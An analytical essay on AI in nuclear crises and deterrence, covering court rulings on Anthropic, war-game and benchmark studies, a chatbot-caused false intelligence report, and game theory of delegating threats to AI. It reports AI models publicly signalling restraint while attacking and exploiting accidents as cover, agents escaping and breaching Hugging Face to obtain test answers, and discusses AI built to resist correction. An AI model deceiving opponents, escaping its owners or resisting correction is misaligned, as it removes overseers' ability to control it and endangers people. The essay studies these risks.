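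On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the department could still choose other suppliers. Uncontradicted evidence showed that the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already in use. The two limits existed only in the contract, so they could not have stopped an operation by themselves. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

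A month later a different court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the department in a case about a different statute. Its two-to-one decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Katsas had also worried at the May hearing that the model was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

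The fear makes sense even if Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, because it could train reluctance into the next one. However, the department tests each new model before approving it, and nothing Judge Lin described suggested that Anthropic had planned sabotage. Every supplier's models are also unpredictable, so the department cannot assume that a replacement for Claude would obey. The dispute may even have weakened deterrence, since a rival that believed the department's warnings would have lowered its estimate of r.

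On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems.

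## AI escalation as a risk and as a threat

An AI that might refuse to retaliate weakens a state's threat. If the AI might instead exceed its orders, it undermines deterrence by raising q, since the adversary could be hit even if it holds back. But the American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a danger nobody fully controls can also put pressure on an opponent. If so, a state might be able to use its AI's unreliability as a threat.

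### Four kinds of escalation

Strategists sort escalation by what the escalating side meant to do. A single day of the Cuban missile crisis, 27 October 1962, offers an example or a near miss of each kind:

- Deliberate escalation: a government knowingly goes further, to gain something or to avoid losing. The air attack and invasion that the American chiefs of staff wanted would have been deliberate.
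- Inadvertent escalation: a government does what it meant to do, without realising that the other side will see it as crossing a line. American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.
- Accidental escalation: a fault or a mistake causes something that nobody intended. An American U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigation error.
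- Unauthorised escalation: somebody in the armed forces acts without permission, as General Grechko did when he had another U-2 shot down over Cuba.

AI could contribute to deliberate, inadvertent, accidental and unauthorised escalation. A planning system might recommend a deliberate attack or misjudge what the enemy will tolerate. A software error could cause an accident, and any action an AI took without orders would be unauthorised. Accidental and unauthorised escalation are harder to tell apart with an AI than with a general. Grechko knew he had no order to fire, but a drone that attacks the wrong ship may have misread its radar or learned the wrong objective.

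### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology but a weaker conventional army, and the other had a stronger army and a leader who liked taking risks. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, fear of a first strike and a regime fighting to survive. Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not.

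On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal could differ from the action, so a model could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted the options from a 44-step "ladder" by the American strategist Herman Kahn and scored them on a scale where 450 marks the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks full nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not their scores.

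The game also had random accidents, in which the program, with a small probability, replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. These represented misunderstandings, technical failures or unauthorised acts. Only the side that suffered the accident knew about it, so its opponent had to guess whether the action was deliberate.

Accidents happened in 86% of the games. The two sides made about 31 moves per game between them, so a roughly 6% chance of an accident on each move would be enough to produce that rate. Forces that rarely have accidents can still be likely to have one during a long crisis.

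The models sometimes tried to use their accidents to their advantage. GPT-5.2 reasoned that one of its accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it would escalate unpredictably. Claude thought that an accident might provide cover for nuclear posturing it had already planned. Gemini decided to exploit the impression that it was more reckless than it was. Claude also once worried that an accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose. A government in the same position might also see some advantage in not admitting to a malfunction.

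### How the models responded to threats

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks, and found that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. The figure fell to 18% once a side had used nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Opponents typically escalated in return. Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, and no model chose one. When models de-escalated, they only reduced the level of violence.

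The 25% suggests that threats would be a poor way to make these models back down. It does not by itself show that the threats backfired, because the opponents might have escalated anyway.

Restraint also fared badly in the open-ended games, where GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents believed it, concluded that they could safely attack, and beat it in all four games it played against other models, even though it had more nuclear power. They had correctly estimated that its r in the condition for deterrence was low.

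GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. It won six of its eight deadline games against other models and used battlefield nuclear weapons in all its deadline games, compared with 17% of its open-ended ones. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns. Just before the deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear campaign, which it described in its written reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the campaign into all-out war.

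The same thing happened in another game, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning. Payne's main text attributes both all-out wars to accidents, although some footnotes describe them as the model's choice. Gemini deliberately started the only other all-out war, by the fourth turn. The accidents in GPT-5.2's games were so destructive because the model had already escalated most of the way to all-out war.

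The numbers are small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that wrote about the uses of unpredictability may have been following its assigned role. The briefing probably doesn't explain all of this behavior, since Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

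### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI published it in August. It contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

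The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (GLM, another Chinese model). Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also had the highest rate of recommending doing nothing, at 58%.

The figure is much higher in Payne's games, where each of the three models used nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. Repetition explains part of the difference, since a 1.9% chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of a game, adds up to a 26% chance over the whole game. The rest probably comes from the game's design, which gave each model a rival that kept escalating and, in over half the games, a deadline. Only GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so differences between models could also play a role.

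The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and at least four agreed 67% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different states may be sensible, and that their test cannot determine whether it is. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

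### What role-play can show about deployed systems

Role-play is a good way to find out whether a model is capable of a behaviour and what triggers it. An inspector who had seen GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would probably have judged it too timid to be dangerous, so anyone certifying a model for crises should also test it under deadlines. Small details can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

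The two studies are much weaker evidence of how often a deployed system would escalate. A model in a game may treat it as a game, in which launching missiles kills nobody, and its training data probably include many novels and war games in which somebody launches them. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

Payne's models also played heads of state, whereas a deployed model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft a list of options. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses or should use these models. Their finding that models answer inconsistently may still be the most useful one for military staff, because an officer who asks an AI a question once, under pressure, may not know that the same question would have produced a different answer a minute later.

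### The false report about a Chinese ship

The closest publicly known case of deployed AI causing a confrontation between nuclear powers is the false report, in the spring of 2026, that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The AI controlled no weapons. Lillis and Cohen first reported the incident publicly for CNN on 18 September, relying on four unnamed sources. Later accounts retell their story, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

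Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the sequence that CNN described:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
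4. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off.

The third step may have done as much harm as the second, because the familiar format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of the same false confidence among leaders making nuclear decisions.

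CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. One source said that the report "almost started a war" (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026), but that is one person's judgement, and China might have answered a boarding with only a furious protest.

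The incident does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of escalation. The officers who sent the aircraft acted deliberately and with authority, but because of a mistake. Beijing would have seen only the boarding party, not the mistake behind it. Even without any goal of its own, the chatbot raised the chance, through an ordinary error, that the United States would use force against a ship that had given it no reason to.

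People caught the mistake only at the last moment. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling argued that a threat of all-out nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe. But a government can credibly do something that might lead to such a war, such as sending warships into a blockade or putting its bombers on alert, because war could then break out without the government deciding to start it. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He described the brink in brinkmanship as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery further down, where the opponent gives way for fear that both sides will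 fall.

The Cuban missile crisis contains something close to an example. When Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American generals were demanding to answer fire with fire, he was partly warning that the president might not be able to hold them back. The Soviets had an obvious way to reduce that danger, because the generals would have much less reason to attack once the Soviets removed the missiles.

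Suppose the target would lose 20 by yielding and 100 in a disaster. Some risk of disaster may remain even if it yields, so yielding is better only if defiance would raise that risk by more than 20 percentage points. This is the condition (r − q)L ≥ B again, where r is now the risk if the target defies the threat, q is the risk if it yields, L = 100 and B = 20.

| Source of the danger | Risk if target defies | Risk if target yields | Expected loss from defying | Expected loss from yielding | Target's choice |
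|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that stands down almost completely | 30% | 2% | 30 | 22 | yields |
| AI that stays half as dangerous | 30% | 15% | 30 | 35 | defies |
| AI that is equally dangerous either way | 30% | 30% | 30 | 50 | defies |
| AI twice as dangerous, and still half as dangerous afterwards | 60% | 30% | 60 | 50 | yields |

In the second row, defiance adds only 15 points of risk, so the threat fails even though defying is as dangerous for the target as in the first row. An uncontrollable AI is useful as a threat only if it becomes much less dangerous when the target complies.

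Schelling's threat requires an AI that its owner cannot fully restrain during the crisis but can reliably turn off afterwards. Some AI failures meet this requirement. Drones that misidentify one target in a thousand cause more accidents when hundreds of them are flying close to enemy forces, and few once they have returned to base. A system that pursues its own goals and resists being switched off is much less suitable, because nothing the threatened state does would make that state safe. A state that has completely lost control of its AI has the least to offer in return for compliance, because it can no longer direct, correct or shut down the system.

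The target must also believe that the state making the threat can switch its AI off. If that state has been warning that it barely controls the AI, it will struggle to convince the target that complying will end the danger.

### Whether leaders would knowingly run the risk

Leaders have taken risks that endangered both sides before. In October 1973 the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops into the Middle East war. An alert makes accidents more likely, but a president can cancel it, and American officials presumably thought they understood roughly how dangerous this one was.

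The threatening state faces the danger too. If it would gain 20 when the target yields and also lose 100 in a disaster, the threat in the first row of the table is worth making only if it is at least 62.5% sure that the target will yield. The threat in the last row is never worth making, because even when the target yields, the remaining 30% risk of disaster gives the threatening state an expected loss of 30, which exceeds its gain of 20. Making the AI more dangerous can therefore restore the pressure on the target but leave the threatening state worse off than if it had made no threat, even if the target yields.

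Nobody would know these percentages in a real crisis. The threatening state might privately put the risk at 30% while the target, having studied different tests, puts it at 5%. The target would then defy a threat that was more dangerous than it thought. If the target instead overestimated the risk, the threatening state could win the dispute even though its AI was quite safe.

Few leaders are likely to choose an unreliable AI to frighten a rival. A leader who wanted only to raise the risk could use an alert instead, which is easier to call off. Handing the decision to a hawkish AI to make a threat believable is a different strategy, because it depends on the AI doing what everyone expects.

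It is easier to imagine leaders coming to make such a threat without having planned it. The Department of War accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, but the resulting forces could still frighten an opponent in a crisis. A president who noticed this might decide to exploit it, much as Payne's models exploited accidents. The government would then also have a reason to delay fixing the alignment, or to keep quiet about any fixes.

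### When both sides do it

The danger grows if both sides rely on AI that might escalate on its own and each waits for the other to back down. If each side's AI has a 1% chance per day of causing a disaster during a crisis, the combined chance is about 18% after ten days and 45% after 30.

This can happen without either side being foolish. Using the same figures as before, a government choosing between giving in today and giving in tomorrow does better to wait if it thinks there is at least an 8% chance that its rival will give in first. Both governments can believe this at once, and can keep believing it every day for a month. Schelling's method depends on one side yielding before the disaster, but it doesn't determine which side will.

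A second unreliable AI also makes each side's threat less effective. The 15% risk left over after yielding in the earlier example could just as easily come from the target's own forces. A government that is unsure it can stop its own AI gains less by giving in, because the fighting may start anyway. The two forces may also trigger each other, since an automated defence has little ability to distinguish a drone approaching by accident from a deliberate attack.

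Payne's games between copies of the same model are weak evidence of how such contests might go. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible but played all 40 turns. With one game per model, chance could explain the difference, but high mutual credibility was evidently not enough to keep the two Claudes from nuclear war.

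## Handing decisions to a hawkish AI in order to be believed

In strategic delegation, a government hands a decision to an agent with different preferences, so that rivals expect a response the government itself would not choose. This leaves as little as possible to chance, unlike brinkmanship, in which a state frightens its opponent with a danger that neither side fully controls. If a president would clearly rather give up a border province than fight for it, rivals can ignore the president's threats to fight. They would have to take those threats more seriously if they came from a general who wanted the war and had the authority to start it. A government could give that authority to an AI built to fight instead.

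### From military commanders to company managers

In 1960, Schelling described how a government or person can make a threat more believable by handing the decision to an agent. The agent will carry out the threat after it has failed, when the employer would find doing so pointless or repellent. Schelling's examples included criminals who use sadists to collect extortion money and governments that openly hand authority to "a military commander of known motivation". The handover has to be public to deter an opponent. President Eisenhower's secret advance orders could help the United States retaliate but did little to frighten Moscow beforehand.

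*Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (Vickers, 1985) opens with Schelling's passage and applies it to business. Suppose a company is considering entering a monopolist's market. The monopolist earns 10 if the newcomer stays out, 4 if it shares the market and 1 if it fights a price war, while the newcomer gains 3 from sharing and loses 2 from a price war. An owner who cares only about profit will share once the newcomer enters. The newcomer can work this out, so it enters. If the owner has already hired a manager whose bonus depends on market share, the manager would fight, so the newcomer stays out and the owner earns 10. Firms that aim to maximize profit therefore don't necessarily earn the most.

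Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when every owner hires such a manager, the incentives owners set depend on how the firms compete. When firms compete over how much to produce, owners reward managers for producing more than profit alone would justify, because a rival that expects high output will cut its own. When they compete on price, owners encourage managers to compete less aggressively, because a rival that expects high prices will raise its own.

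By analogy, a hawkish agent is useful against a rival that backs down from a tough opponent. If the rival responds by getting tougher itself, a government might do better to delegate to a dovish agent. The AI leaders in Payne's war games usually escalated in response to nuclear threats, so a hawkish agent would have been a poor choice against them.

### Delegation in a game of chicken

A state and its rival are in a dispute, and each can hold firm or back down. The first number in each cell is the state's result and the second is the rival's.

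| | Rival backs down | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **State backs down** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **State holds firm** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each side wants to hold firm if the other will back down, and to back down if the other will hold firm. If the rival thinks the state will hold firm with probability p, the rival's expected payoff is 2 − 12p from holding firm and −p from backing down. Backing down is better for the rival when p is above 2/11, about 18%.

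Now the state gives the decision to an AI that always holds firm, proves this to the rival and destroys its means of taking the decision back. The rival gets −10 if it also holds firm and −1 if it backs down, so it backs down, and the state gets 2. Even if the rival knows that the government is terrified of war, it can no longer exploit that fear.

The rival can also delegate, though. If both sides do so at once, both machines hold firm and each side loses 10, even though the machines worked as their designers intended.

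Whether to delegate is therefore also a game of chicken. If both states would back down without their machines, delegating is the better choice only when the chance that the other side is also delegating is below 18%. Going first is an advantage only if the rival learns of it in time. A government that has spent months secretly building such a system may announce it just as its rival finishes its own.

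### Why citizens might want a warlike leader

The payoffs in chicken are fixed, but in *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) let countries pay each other to avoid fighting and asked what kind of leader citizens would want. They define a leader's "bias" as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country does, while one with a bias of 3 gives gains three times as much weight relative to losses.

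In the main example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10% of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. For an ordinary citizen, the expected gain and loss from conquest cancel out, so war costs 10 on average, and an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of 3 counts gains three times over, and so values war at 0.5 × 40 × 3 − 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 30. This leader also counts a payment three times over, so a payment of 10 is just enough to buy peace.

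| Leaders | What happens | Average result for each country |
|---|---|---|
| Both unbiased | Peace, no payment | 0, 0 |
| One with a bias of 3, one unbiased | The unbiased leader pays 10 | 10, −10 |
| Both with a bias of 3 | War | −10, −10 |

Peaceful citizens can therefore gain from having a leader more warlike than they are, provided the other country doesn't have one too. This gain depends on countries being able to bargain with payments or concessions. Otherwise, a warlike leader could only take the citizens into wars they didn't want, and they would prefer an unbiased one. The example also assumes that a leader who accepts a payment then keeps the peace.

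Citizens may have to choose a leader before they know what sort of crisis is coming. Jackson and Morelli model this by letting the spoils of war be either 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth. If the spoils are 60%, a more hawkish leader, with a bias of 3, would demand about 16.7, which is more than the other side will pay, so war follows. A milder leader, with a bias of 2, would settle for 5 if the spoils are 40% and 10 if they are 60%. If a country must choose before it knows the spoils but is 90% sure they will be 40%, it expects to gain 8 from the more hawkish leader and 5.5 from the milder one, so it picks the more hawkish leader despite a 10% chance of war.

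Engineers would face a similar choice if they had to set an AI's aggressiveness years before the crisis in which it mattered. A long peace would not prove that they had chosen well. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to long-serving leaders and finds that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay.

### When the rival cannot see the delegation

If the state in the game of chicken delegates in secret, the rival's choice can't depend on the delegation. If the state expects the rival to hold firm, it would lose 10 by using a hawkish agent and only 1 by telling its agent to back down. The rival understands this, so it has no more reason to yield than before.

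Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a hidden contract can't commit an agent if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between employer and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. But he expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. A contract written only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then also commit the agent against outsiders.

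Something similar could happen with weapons. A rival that has never seen the software in a state's drones may still know that the state's radio links are easy to jam. From that, it can guess that the drones must be able to fight without instructions and that nobody could call them off in a battle. The state would then have made a commitment that it never intended as a threat.

A handover that the state can reverse is also weak. Once the rival has held firm, the government must choose between losing 10 and losing 1, so it will override the machine. A rival that expects this can ignore the machine, just as it could ignore a hawkish general whom the president can dismiss.

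### Whether a rival could check an AI delegate

Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that automation should make nuclear threats more believable because a computer won't hold back from a ruinous launch unless someone programs it to. This applies more to a simple launch program than to a language model, which may refuse to launch.

Another advantage of software over a general is that others can in principle read it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes "program equilibrium", an idea from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which players commit to programs and inspect each other's code before they interact. In chicken, a state could submit a program that backs down if the rival's program is identical and holds firm otherwise. If both sides submit this program, both get 0. If only one does, its program holds firm and the other side gets at most −1. Delegating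 to programs that both sides can inspect could therefore keep the peace.

But this breaks down, as *Conditional Recall* notes, when players can't fully inspect the code or when somebody can change it afterwards. Rivals would face both problems. A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers that engineers did not write by hand, and reading them doesn't reveal how the model would act in a crisis. A rival could learn more by testing the model, but the state would have to hand it over. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think states are highly unlikely to share even the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says that even how each military is integrating AI, in broad terms, is a "well-kept secret".

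The rival would also need to know that the model it examined is the one that controls the weapons. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists cryptography and trusted hardware among the tools that let people delegate conditional commitments to machines. A tamper-resistant chip could, for instance, sign a statement identifying the model it is running. But the chip can't show what it is connected to, so a state could run the examined model on one computer and control its missiles from another.

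The hardest thing for the state to prove is that it cannot override the AI. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that if a commitment relies on modifying a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the user can escape it by shutting the agent down. A general could also cut the power to a launch system or tell crews to disconnect the warheads. To rule this out, the state would have to make itself unable to stop its own weapons and let its enemy verify that it had done so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high and can make extortion easier.

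Weaker evidence might be enough. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a demonstration of the system, private messages to the target, or a public announcement that would embarrass the leader if it proved false. They think the claim would be more plausible from a government that was losing a war, or from an autocrat who distrusted the army. Spies might also confirm the claim.

A rival may back down even if it only partly believes that a state has handed the decision to a machine. In the game of chicken, suppose the rival sees a 10% chance that the government itself would hold firm, and a 10% chance that its supposedly irrevocable machine is real. The overall chance of meeting a firm opponent is then 19%, just above the 18% at which the rival backs down. But this means a state can gain by pretending to have a machine, and its rival will allow for that. If the rival lowers its estimate for the machine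 from 10% to 5%, the overall chance falls to 14.5% and the rival holds firm. The two then go to war unless the state was bluffing and backs down.

### A delegate that its owner cannot predict

Schelling's commander is useful because everybody knows what the commander wants. A state with a misaligned AI may not know what the AI will do, so it cannot make a reliable promise to anyone else. GPT-5.2, for example, was usually restrained in Payne's games, but not when they had a deadline.

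The table shows two ways unpredictability can damage the threat. Under the table's assumptions, when the rival backs down, the AI either takes the disputed prize, and the rival loses 1, or attacks anyway, and both sides lose 10.

| AI delegate | Chance it holds firm if defied | Chance it attacks after the rival yields | Rival's result from defying | Rival's result from yielding | Rival's choice |
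|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable hawk | 100% | 0% | −10 | −1 | yields |
| Hawk that usually refuses to fight | 20% | 0% | −0.4 | −1 | defies |
| Hawk that may attack anyway | 60% | 50% | −5.2 | −5.5 | defies |

The state may lose by delegating to the AI even if the rival yields, because the AI might attack anyway. If it does so with probability u, the state's expected payoff is 2 − 12u, which is negative when u is above one in six.

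Better alignment would not fully solve the problems with this strategy, because an AI that always follows its commanders' current wishes does not make their threat more credible. The rival needs only to change the commanders' minds, and the prospect of war may do that. To add credibility, the AI would have to carry out its government's original order even after the government reversed it. Engineers would have to design it to resist correction, which they normally regard as a serious fault. If the system then ignored an order to stand down, officers might be unable to tell whether it was working as designed or pursuing an objective of its own.

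A simple machine avoids part of this problem. A short program that launches when a sensor trips is easier to predict, and to explain to an enemy, than a model that has learned from examples. But it will also launch if a fault trips the sensor. A state that mainly wants others to believe its threat therefore has a reason to prefer a machine with no judgement, even though recognising a false alarm takes judgement.

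### How the British public and MPs responded

Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated threats on people in a country that might be the target of one. They chose an offensive threat because nuclear threats are hardest to believe when a state is trying to keep something it has seized. In 1999, for instance, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. Sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite this as a failure.

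The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russia's AI would make it, launching automatically if it detected a NATO attack. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version adds that the system is already on.

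The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read different versions of a Russian nuclear threat. Those who read about automation put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher. They were also more reluctant to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. But 42% to 47% of participants, depending on the version, still supported crossing the line. Automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament, although the researchers had predicted that it would increase both.

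The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents. It dropped the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, since a real system might well have an override. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that part of the first result depended on telling people outright that no human would decide.

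The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. Automating the threat barely changed how likely they thought a nuclear attack was. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the average estimates as 38.5% without automation and 39.1% with it. The average was 34.3% after a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, so making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimates more than automating it did. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

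Oddly, the MPs were more inclined to give way to the automated threat even though they found it no more likely to be real. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could reason with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented threat would be a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study can't show which explanation is right. Nine points is also only about ten or eleven people in a sample of 117.

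In the first study, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed out, by more than 13 points. In the condition (r − q)L ≥ B, r and q therefore rose by about the same amount, so the automated threat should not have deterred NATO any better. Perhaps it did because respondents expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way. Or perhaps they reacted to the total danger instead of how much their own choice would change it. In that case, the threat worked at least partly as brinkmanship, through fear of an accident rather than the apparent certainty of the response.

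In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "modest" and oppose automating nuclear launch. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers, and neither the public nor most MPs would make the decision in a war. The scenario covered one aggressor and one target, and its machine followed a tripwire rule, so the results are weak evidence about a hawkish AI that decides for itself when to fight. The most important limitation is that respondents were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system existed. A real government would have to reach that conclusion from spies, intercepted messages and the threatening state's own claims.

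## Telling a state's attack from its AI's malfunction

When a foreign drone hits a warship, the ship's government needs to know which system fired, whether anyone ordered it to, and who is responsible for the damage. The answers can point to different parties. If one state's hackers take over another state's drone, the two states may argue for years about which of them owes compensation.

When human forces attack, their identity is usually strong evidence of their government's intent, although this reasoning misled Kennedy's advisers when a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. If rivals know that a state's AI sometimes acts without orders, they can infer much less about the government's intent from the fact that its drone attacked.

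### Finding the system and finding the order

Forensic evidence is most useful for identifying which system attacked. Missile debris carries serial numbers, and radar can follow a flight path back towards the launch site. An AI that attacks through computer networks is harder to trace. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents had worked through an unsecured program belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs, so anyone tracing the attack would have reached a bystander first.

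OpenAI, which owned the agents, was also slow to find out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July. OpenAI's staff began to see signs that their agents had escaped only on the following weekend, and the company came forward on 21 July. A government in that position could deny an attack in good faith and then have to retract the denial, and few would believe its next statement.

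Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that an AI agent is hard to trace because the victim sees what it did while the company hosting the model has the logs, and neither can match the two alone. They propose planting a "canary", such as an unusual reference code, in material the agent will read. The hosting company then searches its logs for the code to find the account running the agent. This worked reliably in their tests, but it requires an honest host and doesn't cover agents that run on their owner's computers, as a military's most sensitive systems probably would. War makes tracing harder. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn that outsiders may detect harm in a conflict zone but be unable to trace it to a rogue AI, although better satellite imagery could help.

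A canary also identifies only an account, so it can't show whether anyone ordered the attack. The suspected state holds most of the evidence about orders. Its logs could show which messages and sensor data the AI received and what the AI did next. A properly signed order to attack would be strong evidence of intent, but the absence of one would prove little because officials could have deleted it. Records of the model's version and training would let investigators run a copy on the same sensor data. If the copy also fires without an order, a malfunction becomes more plausible, unless the state deliberately trained the model to do this.

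The victim can study the attacker's behaviour without anyone's permission. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, noticed that the agent had issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out. A spy might be just as careful, but the agents were seeking the answers to a test called ExploitGym, which an intelligence service would have little obvious reason to want.

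An ordered attack would normally hit something valuable at a useful moment, so a drone that sinks a fishing boat on a quiet day looks faulty. This reasoning fails if the AI has goals of its own and pursues them competently, because it might choose its targets as sensibly as a general would.

### Why a claim of malfunction is hard to believe

A state whose AI has malfunctioned will want to say so, but a state that attacked on purpose has reason to make the same claim. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 50 are deliberate attacks and 50 are malfunctions. All 50 states with a real malfunction declare it, and 40 of the 50 attackers falsely claim one. Of these 90 claims, 40 are false, so hearing the claim lowers a victim's estimate of the probability that the attack was deliberate only from 50% to 44%.

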